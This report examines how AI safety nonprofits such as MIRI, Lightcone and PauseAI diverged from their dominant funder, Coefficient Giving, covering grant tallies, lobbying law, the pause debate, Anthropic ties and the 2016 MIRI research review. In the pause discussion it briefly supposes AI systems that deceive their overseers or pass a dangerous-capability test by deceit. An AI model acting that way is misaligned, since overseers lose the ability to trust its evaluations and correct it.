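# AI safety organizations that pursued strategies their largest funder did not favor

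## Who is the largest funder, and what counts as diverging from it?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many AI safety organizations are nonprofits that rely on donations, and most of the donated money comes from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

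Some organizations in the field pursued strategies that this funder declined to fund, stopped funding or argued against. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that spent most of its history on mathematical research into AI, now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, meaning an indefinite stop secured by international treaty. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The PauseAI groups, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organize protests and petition politicians for a pause, meaning a temporary stop to the training of more capable systems. Several other small groups lobby for strict AI laws. All of these count as "dissenting organizations" in this report, though they dissented in different ways and to different degrees.

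### From the donors to a grant

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It described its change of name from Open Philanthropy as part of a plan to advise more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Moskovitz and Tuna are still its main donors. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away (Smith, 2026), and they have also covered its running costs (Open Philanthropy, *Governance*). Other donors gave more than $300 million on its advice over about two years, but mostly for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

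Good Ventures has no full-time staff, relies on recommendations from its two advisers, and accepts no unsolicited requests. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and spent about $4 million on its own other interests. An AI safety group that wants Good Ventures' money therefore has to interest Open Philanthropy first.

At Coefficient, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. The grant then comes from the Good Ventures Foundation, from a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities), or from one of Coefficient's own grantmaking bodies. The donors also oversee Coefficient. Tuna chairs both boards described in Coefficient Giving's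 *Our Structure*, and Moskovitz is a member of each.

Treating the whole chain as one actor can be misleading, as the events of 2024 show, though many grantees do so because of the overlap. That year, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" amounting to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, some of them in AI safety. It said that the foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the notice, *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz told a critic that many people working at Open Philanthropy agreed with the critic and disagreed with him. He also said he had gone along with his adviser's expansion: "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much."

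A refusal can thus come from a grantmaker who never writes the recommendation, the colleague who has to approve it, the foundation, or Moskovitz himself. These look much alike to the applicant, but a junior grantmaker's lack of interest is much weaker evidence of what the largest funder thinks than a decision by the donors.

### The scale of the money

The most complete public tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, which last updated it on November 1, 2026. The shares and totals in this table come from adding up its rows.

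| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share of 2025 total | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 0.2% | $4M (successor fund) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M |
| Seven others | $31M | 5% | $234M |
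| Total | $566M | | $1,852M |

Longview advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. Two smaller funders matter more to the dissenting organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds in which outside evaluators recommend how to spend money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new projects. It closed in August 2026, and a successor replaced it.

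The table doesn't include the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning nonprofit that also makes grants and got most of its endowment from a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin. Manifund separately mentions eight FLI grants in 2025, totaling $7.08 million. Adding them would lower Coefficient's share to 71%.

The 72% is an estimate, and Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses. Its figure for Coefficient combines the public lists of two funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for "GCR opportunities" ($85 million), which covers global catastrophic risks, not only AI. Coefficient Giving puts its own 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would make the share 69%. Counting the AI fund alone gives 67%. Some rows overlap because one fund makes grants through another, but the known overlap for 2025 is under $2 million. Astralis,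 a European pooled fund, has no 2025 figure, although it reports deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even with the lowest figure for Coefficient, FLI added and all of Astralis's early giving counted in 2025, Coefficient's share is about 63%.

The tally also excludes money that organizations raise from the public and money that groups such as FLI spend on their own campaigns. It covers large grants, where the funder is most dominant.

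For 2026 the expected share falls to 54%, even though Coefficient's giving more than doubles. This estimate is less certain. A job advertisement from Coefficient Giving describes about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, whereas its September post describes more than $1 billion for AI work alone. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of the grants behind its row. Moskovitz personally provides $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, so the row that looks most like an alternative to him now includes his money. There are also fewer new funders than the growth suggests. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time.

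### What "did not favor" can mean

A funder can argue against a strategy, stop an existing grant, reject an application, or judge the work good but just below its bar for funding. It may also never have considered the work because nobody asked it to. The largest funder's critics and defenders often conflate these cases, but each needs different evidence.

Argument is the easiest to document because it leaves a text, such as an essay, an interview, or a published grant write-up that states reservations. It still matters who wrote or said it, because a program officer's personal blog post does not bind Good Ventures, and a remark by Moskovitz may not describe what his adviser's staff believe.

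The evidence that a funder stopped a grant can be the date of the last payment, a notice to the grantee, or a statement by the funder. The grants list alone is a poor guide, since many grants run for two or three years and a gap between entries may only mean that the money has not run out. Stopping a grant also doesn't imply a low opinion of the work. Good Ventures said in 2024 that its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that its leaders had stretched themselves too thin. Moskovitz was less diplomatic. He wrote that every area took some of his energy, and that causes in which he lacked conviction took more. His example was insect welfare, which he preferred to leave to a donor who felt strongly about it. His comments show that he did not favor such causes, but not that he thought the work was harmful.

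Rejections are harder, because usually only the applicant talks. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave an account in the same forum discussion of asking Open Philanthropy to support Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help additional donors distribute money. By his telling, six months of delay ended with a message that the funder would support none of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong, before anyone had asked how much money he wanted. His best guess was that nobody had seriously considered the request. If so, the applicant himself could not tell a rejection on the merits from a failure to look. (Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy may have dissuaded him, without confirming the details.)

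Showing that work fell just below a funder's bar requires a ranking or a score. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published something similar in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what its evaluators would have funded beyond the money Tallinn provided. Coefficient publishes no comparable list, but it says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

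The growth in Coefficient's budget is indirect evidence of why it turned an organization down. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit about six times as much in 2026. An organization that narrowly missed the bar in 2024 had a fair chance of clearing it two years later, unless competing applicants improved as quickly as the budget grew. If an organization applied again and stayed unfunded throughout, Coefficient probably had some other objection to it.

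Some unfunded groups never asked Coefficient for money. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, so a group can miss out because no grantmaker contacted it. This happens often because staff time is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and warns that without the hire the money would usually go unspent. A group may also stay away because it expects a refusal. If it then changes its plans to look more fundable, that is funder pressure, meaning a change in what an organization does or says because of the expected effect on its grants. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he had not intended it.

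For these reasons, the lack of a recorded grant shows very little by itself. The grant may exist but be unlisted. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omitted the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to the new alignment research organization Resolution, as well as more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research. A missing entry is evidence of opposition only when there is other evidence too, such as a written objection, a refused application or a withdrawal that the funder explained.

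### The terms of a grant

Even a grant does not always show clearly whether the funder favors the recipient's strategy. An unrestricted grant, also called general support, lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission, while a restricted grant pays for a named project. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years as general support, which expresses confidence in the whole institution. Paying for LessWrong while refusing to fund Lightcone's other programs supports only part of the organization's work, and an organization in that position is both a grantee and a dissenter. A restricted grant can also indirectly support work the donor dislikes. If a donor pays for the website, the recipient can spend the money it would have used for the website on that work instead.

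How quickly a funder's withdrawal affects a recipient depends on the recipient's runway, which is its reserves divided by its rate of spending. A group with $3 million in the bank that spends $2 million a year can last 18 months with no income. An exit grant, a final payment that gives an organization time to replace a departing funder, lengthens the runway. A group may therefore close a year or two after the decision that caused the closure.

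A matching grant pays out only to the extent that other donors give the same amount. Tallinn attached a related condition to his support for Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking program that Lightcone launched in 2026, offering $10 million if other funders supplied $10 million. Such terms can draw in new donors, but a group that counts a match as income before raising its half overstates how long its money will last. Funders sometimes limit a group's dependence on them by capping their own share. Coefficient and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20% of its operating expenses.

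### The legal limits on lobbying

US tax law also limits who can pay for advocacy. Most nonprofits in this field are 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct gifts to them, and in return lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of what they do. Because that phrase is vague, a charity can elect a numerical limit instead: 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under this limit, a charity that spends $3 million a year can spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators.

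A "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) can lobby to further its purpose without any such limit, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face the tightest rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a penalty tax, and it cannot earmark a grant for lobbying. It can still give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, which is one reason unrestricted money is worth more to advocates than the same sum tied to a project.

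Lobbying in this legal sense is narrower than campaigning. It means taking a position on specific legislation, either with lawmakers or in an appeal that tells the public to contact them. A book arguing that AI development must stop counts as charitable education if it makes a reasoned case, and a proposed treaty generally counts as legislation only once US representatives have begun to negotiate it. So MIRI can use ordinary charitable money to pay for much of its work arguing for a halt, while a group that mainly works to pass bills needs donors willing to give without a tax deduction.

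The largest funder can fund lobbying through the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that is one of Coefficient's grantmaking bodies. Money already in the Good Ventures Foundation cannot pay for a lobbying campaign this way, but new money from Moskovitz and Tuna could. Where they have not funded a particular lobby, the law may have made the gift more expensive, but it did not forbid it.

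## What has the largest funder said and paid for on slowing AI development?

Coefficient Giving has no official position on whether AI development should slow down. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it introduced a collection of its staff's writings on AI by warning that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. The dissenting organizations therefore departed from its pattern of spending and the opinions of a few influential people, rather than from a written policy. One of those people wrote in 2023 that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

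### What the money pays for

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that the organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its AI grants across work that looks useful in many possible futures. He called its traditional way of choosing grants "relatively strategy-agnostic", meaning that any proposal promising enough good per dollar should get funding. He also warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. A campaign for a pause could qualify under this approach, but its organizers would have to convince a grantmaker that it does as much good per dollar as a research lab, and its effects are harder to estimate.

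Coefficient's funding for technical research has grown much faster than the rest of its safety funding. Berger reported that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If those sums are part of the $168 million and $351 million that Coefficient reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, the technical share rose from 27% to 45% in a year. Coefficient didn't mention governance in describing either total, so they don't show how much went to policy work.

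The examples below come mostly from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post and its call for governance proposals. The figure for ARENA, a program that trains engineers for alignment research, comes from Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

| Kind of work | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Resolution | $160M |
| Technical research | Redwood Research | More than $70M over two years |
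| Benchmarks and data on AI progress | Epoch AI | $68M over three years |
| Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | A new institute under Jacob Tsimerman | $10M to start |
| Training | ARENA | About $1.04M in 2025 |
| Governance | A typical first-time grantee | $200,000 to $2M a year |

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is the clearest description of the policy work it wants. The request listed six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy proposals, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The list does not include a pause or a halt, though some of the subjects are closely related. On the policies of AI companies, Coefficient invited work on "red lines" for scaling and on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if its models reach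 a certain capability. A study of how governments could verify a treaty that limits AI training would fit under international governance.

For a campaigning group, the conditions probably matter more than the subjects. Coefficient set a higher standard for general support than for projects, and expected an applicant's plans to closely resemble its past successes. It discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims. For research, it preferred people working at or with an established institution. A young protest group would struggle to meet these conditions whatever it proposed, as would an older organization that had just changed its strategy. Coefficient also warned that it would rarely give feedback on initial applications, so a rejected group would usually not learn why.

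By 2026 Coefficient's leadership had become much more worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive. Berger conceded in March that people who expected it soon had made more accurate predictions than he had, but he still thought Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Six months later the head of its AI and biosecurity work wrote that transformative AI might arrive soon and that the world wasn't ready for it. In August alone, the organization had committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

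Many dissenting groups start from a similar forecast but conclude that development has to stop until safety research and government catch up. Coefficient has responded by funding efforts to help both catch up faster. One reason, Berger told Smith in September 2026, is that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people it has trained. This approach works only if there is enough time for that preparation.

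### What its people wrote about a pause

The fullest discussion is *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, but he said at the start of the post that the views were his own. He estimated that if advanced systems arrived soon on the existing trajectory, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) would be between 10% and 90%. He also saw more than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, too soon for adequate protections.

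He wrote that if everyone shared his views, regulators around the world would stop general improvements in AI capability, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic advances that contribute to more capable systems. The pause would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before the next dangerous step. He thought a series of such pauses might reasonably last decades. His pause is close to the halt that MIRI now campaigns for, because it would be enforced worldwide and have no set end date.

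Karnofsky did not campaign for a pause, because he feared that advocates would get only a "partial pause". Some countries might stop AI development while researchers moved to countries that had not. A ban might cover large training runs but not chip production or work on better algorithms, so that progress would be very fast once the ban ended. Weak rules might drive out cautious developers and leave the field to reckless ones. Politicians might also regulate the wrong thing.

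He thought a US law against training runs above the scale of the best existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgment. In a footnote about advocating for particular policies, he wrote that "at least someone should be trying it", partly to learn whether campaigners could mobilize the public.

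Karnofsky put his own effort into responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company names capabilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to pause if it reaches them before the matching protections are in place. He saw these policies as a compromise with people less worried than he was. He also wrote that the policies alone could not contain the risks, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies impose on themselves.

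Six months earlier, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had proposed something stricter. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed measures that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. According to a summary of the piece, they include security and testing requirements, as well as licenses for large computing clusters and for developing frontier models. A licensing authority could stop a training run by refusing a license, so this proposal is close to what some of the groups lobbying for strict AI laws want. But Muehlhauser began by saying that the US generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation, according to the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum.

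It is less clear than in Karnofsky's case whether Muehlhauser's list represented his employer's position. The list appeared on Open Philanthropy's website, but *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a repost on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes a note that he was not speaking for the organization in any official capacity. Muehlhauser still works there and co-recommended the $68 million grant to Epoch. His list is good evidence that someone could support licensing and hold a senior job at the funder, but weak evidence that the funder would pay for a campaign for licensing.

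Moskovitz was less enthusiastic about a pause in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025. He described the people who want one as "a particular subgroup" of effective altruists, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and said he was "not on that letter". He didn't say which letter, but he probably meant FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He said Open Philanthropy had been more measured, at least in its rhetoric.

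In the same interview he called AI "really dangerous" and argued for developing it more slowly. He expected a serious accident, followed by a backlash that would hurt the AI labs and his own company, and thought that more care now would let everyone move faster later. This is an argument for companies to be cautious, which doesn't require a government to stop them. He also said he had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but hadn't had time to pursue the arguments.

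Later statements from the staff express more alarm but do not endorse stopping AI development. In May 2026 Coefficient published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026). Rosenfeld, the deputy director of its work on catastrophic risks, had written the letter to tell family and friends why the current trajectory worried him. Coefficient said it wanted more people to have such conversations. Berger's letter and the September post convey similar urgency, but neither recommends slowing AI development.

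### Conditions or an immediate halt

Part of the case for conditional safeguards is that they could win majority support. Some people think the risks are remote, expect safety research to keep up, or care most about keeping the US ahead of its rivals. Few of them will support stopping AI development now, but many could agree that it should stop if a model shows a specified dangerous capability and the protections are missing. Karnofsky expected this wider agreement to produce better-designed and better-enforced regulation. He also expected any ideal rule to be very hard to write, and wanted companies to make a first attempt that lawmakers could learn from.

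An early ban could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years, while the stock of AI chips and the efficiency of training methods each double every year. When the ban ends, developers have the equivalent of 16 times as much computing power as when it began. The growth rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever a ban restricts training without also restricting chips and algorithms.

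A halt would also delay some safety research. According to Coefficient Giving, more capable models had made experimental safety work more tractable by early 2025, and funding and talent had become its main limits. Researchers studying how advanced systems deceive their overseers, for example, learn more from systems that can deceive. Conditional rules would let researchers study each generation of models before companies build the next, if the rules leave enough time between generations.

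Supporters of a halt reply that the conditions have already been met. Karnofsky himself thought in 2023 that a modest increase in scale might produce catastrophically dangerous models and that the protections were far from ready. If he was right, a rule to stop when danger is plausible and protections are missing would require stopping immediately. Waiting for a test to confirm the danger works only if somebody can design the test in time and the model does not pass it by accident or deceit.

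They also object to letting companies judge their own compliance. A company that fears losing to a competitor has a reason to set lenient conditions, conclude that it has met them, or rewrite them. Many critics therefore want to require developers to prove to an outside body that their next system is safe before training it. Karnofsky is closer to these critics in thinking that regulation should go further than company policy, but he was willing to start with the companies.

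Some critics were angrier about what they saw as a lack of candor. They accused people in AI safety of privately believing that development should stop while publicly promoting milder measures, and so making the demand for a stop look eccentric. Karnofsky partly agreed, and worried that people might mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported. He wrote the post partly to prevent that.

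Commenters on his post also disagreed about how popular a pause would be. One cited surveys suggesting considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, and thought that moral stigma could slow the industry even without new laws. Another doubted that this support would last if the pause included hardware, because that could effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia and cause large job losses. Surveys that leave out those consequences can't show whether people would accept them.

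Much of this dispute is about whether a campaign for a full stop is more likely to lead to a durable moratorium or to a patchy, temporary ban. Karnofsky's uncertainty about the answer is a good reason for one person to work on something else, but a poor reason for a large funder to leave every such campaign unfunded, because the campaigns would produce some of the missing evidence.

### Grants for advocacy

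Nobody has established whether Coefficient has ever given money to an organization that was then campaigning for a pause, a halt or strict licensing. Its 2026 strategy statements name no such recipient, but they name few recipients of any kind, and its public database omits some very large grants. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI doesn't count, because it paid for research before MIRI turned to campaigning. Moskovitz's personal gifts to some dissenting groups in 2026 don't show what Coefficient recommends. One confirmed grant would disprove the claim that Coefficient never funds such groups, but it wouldn't show that Coefficient favors them.

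Coefficient Giving has funded activism on other issues, so a general dislike of activism can't explain the pattern. Its animal welfare grantees improve conditions on farms largely by winning commitments from companies. It was also the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing in American cities. Berger made some of the first housing grants himself, when almost no organizers were working on the issue, and they were enough to make his employer the movement's biggest funder. He cites them as proof that small, unpromising early grants can succeed, an argument that supporters of a small pause group could use in their own applications.

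Moskovitz also told Stratechery that Coefficient was involved in the US restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad ("we certainly were involved in the chip exports"), though he did not say which grants he meant. The restrictions slow AI development in countries that cannot buy the chips, chiefly China. His remark suggests that Coefficient was willing to support slowing some developers, which is very different from asking American companies to stop.

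In December 2025, Coefficient advertised for a program officer to build the "strategic communications capacity" of the AI governance field, according to Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*. By September 2026 it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient listed advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps in the field, which it blamed mainly on a shortage of promising applications. Groups that already campaign for a pause may find that explanation unconvincing, since the shortage they face is money. But whether an application is promising depends on its strategy as well as the applicants' competence, and Coefficient may think these groups' strategy is mistaken.

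An experimental grant of $2 million, the upper end of a typical first year, would be about 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The political risk could be larger. Smith reported that industry critics who think safety fears are overstated already target Coefficient, and a grant to a pause campaign would give them a new argument against grantees who advise governments. Coefficient has not given this as its reason, and it would apply less to a grant for research on how a pause might work.

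### The ties to Anthropic

Critics suspect the funder of protecting Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a halt, and several people connected to the funder have had a stake in the company's success. The harshest critics say the funder wants Anthropic to win the race to advanced AI.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and in October 2025 he told Stratechery that he was a board observer, who can attend board meetings but not vote. He raised the conflict himself, saying that supporting a lab that does safety research can also mean supporting dangerous capabilities, and that he did not feel "super resolved" about it. He did not disclose the size of his stake or what he had done with it, so it is unclear from the interview how much he would personally lose if development stopped.

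Karnofsky's connection is closer. He disclosed at the start of his 2023 post that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in early 2025. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* article still lists him as one of the organization's five directors, alongside Moskovitz, Tuna, Berger and Divesh Makan. If that list is current, an Anthropic employee helps oversee the largest funder of AI safety.

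Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount what someone writes, but it doesn't remove the incentive. The 2023 post gives mixed evidence on whether Karnofsky was trying to protect Anthropic. His preferred policy would have stopped the company from training more capable models, which would be an odd proposal if that were his aim. The compromise he worked for would have let it continue until a dangerous capability appeared, which critics find convenient for the company.

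Future donations may create a stronger incentive than the old investment. Smith called Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and reported that it would likely become one of the two main channels for charitable money from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. One estimate put the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion. A halt to frontier development would probably shrink that sum, and publicly supporting a halt could deter the donors. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not". He said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies, and that it tried to share notes with the OpenAI Foundation too.

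However, a financial interest in Anthropic doesn't reliably predict opposition to slowing AI. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led the 2021 Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, yet he favors speed limits and off-switches for AI.

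## Why did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI while doubting its research?

MIRI and its largest funder disagreed about research years before MIRI began campaigning for a halt. Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.8 million in grants to MIRI, although its technical advisers were mostly skeptical that the work would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy publicly explained the first two decisions in much more detail than funders usually give.

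### What MIRI worked on

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and held conferences about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and shifted to mathematical research. Its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, aimed to develop a general theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, so that designers could build systems that reliably do what people intend.

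Much of this work was on "logical uncertainty". Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi, so a sensible gambler would give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from mathematics and each possibility must therefore have a probability of zero or one. MIRI wanted rules for assigning reasonable probabilities to statements that a reasoner has no time to prove.

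MIRI also studied "reflective reasoning". Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its own successor. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent logical system strong enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust a successor that uses the same logic. MIRI looked for ways around this problem.

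Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, did not expect real AI systems to run on formal logic. Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that he expected any very capable system to face questions it could not fully work out, and that he considered logic the simplest setting for studying them. He doubted that people could make a smarter-than-human system's reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of how it worked. Ordinary machine learning research was producing useful fixes for particular faults, but he thought other researchers would do that work without MIRI.

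Soares attributed most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions. He thought aligning an advanced system without this understanding would be much harder than they expected, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI was developed first.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result. At the funder's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff. This would help show what an additional researcher might contribute, and it avoided older collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

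Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper. The four were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the unpublished result, a method called logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

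Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the reviewers' opinions varied a lot from paper to paper. The best-received paper was on reflection, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who built a working version of one solution in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its outside reviewer found it exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But neither of the advisers who read it thought the underlying problem was likely to matter for practical AI systems.

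A paper on predicting the results of ever-longer computations received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks, and found errors in the proofs but suspected they could be fixed. The same reviewer said that assuming unlimited computing power almost defeated the purpose of a theory about reasoners that have too little of it. "Inductive Coherence", a related paper, gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but its reviewers complained that the method was far too slow to use.

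Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers were technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems come from deep learning, so the advisers have so far been right about what kind of AI to prepare for. It is still unclear whether anyone can align such systems without the understanding that MIRI wanted.

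### Why it still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of the review. It recommended $500,000 for one year instead, when MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mainly because it doubted its own assessment of the research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, because MIRI was less likely than most researchers to get money from traditional sources.

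The other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had helped define the alignment problem and had inspired or supported other people whose work Open Philanthropy valued. A grant would probably bring more researchers into a small field and preserve an unusually pessimistic view. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review, and expected to ask for more of their time. Its staff thought they could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000 to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

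Besides its reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and too little experience with machine learning. It also believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it expected more harm of this kind. Because MIRI later made public persuasion central to its work, the concern about communication may have mattered more in the long run than the judgment of the papers.

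Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after a year and would reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI accepted much of the criticism. In its grant announcement, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on long computations was compelling alone. The first paper's method kept probabilities consistent with the logical relations between statements, while the second's learned from observed patterns. The simplest methods for doing each were incompatible, and attempts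 to combine them led to logical induction. On speed, he replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so a very slow method was progress.

Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. He gave the paper on long computations an 8% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer, and "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance. He was less accurate about the reflection paper, having given it a 10% chance of the warm reception it received. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did, and MIRI then published clarifications of the proof.

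MIRI expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the negative reviews are weak evidence that it had failed. But a funder has little to go on when only a research program's own members can judge its work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's warning and said it had found no compelling alternative.

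Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known researcher, had a more basic objection to judging the work by its difficulty. Before the reviews, he wrote that progress in AI safety consisted mainly of clearer concepts, and that techniques useful in a real system would probably have simple cores that a reviewer would think obvious. The outside reviewers had to estimate how long someone else would need to produce similar results, and the kind of work Yudkowsky valued most would score badly on that question.

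### The later grants

Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to MIRI.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main reason given | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the review, and MIRI's past influence | Nick Beckstead |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction | Nick Beckstead |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
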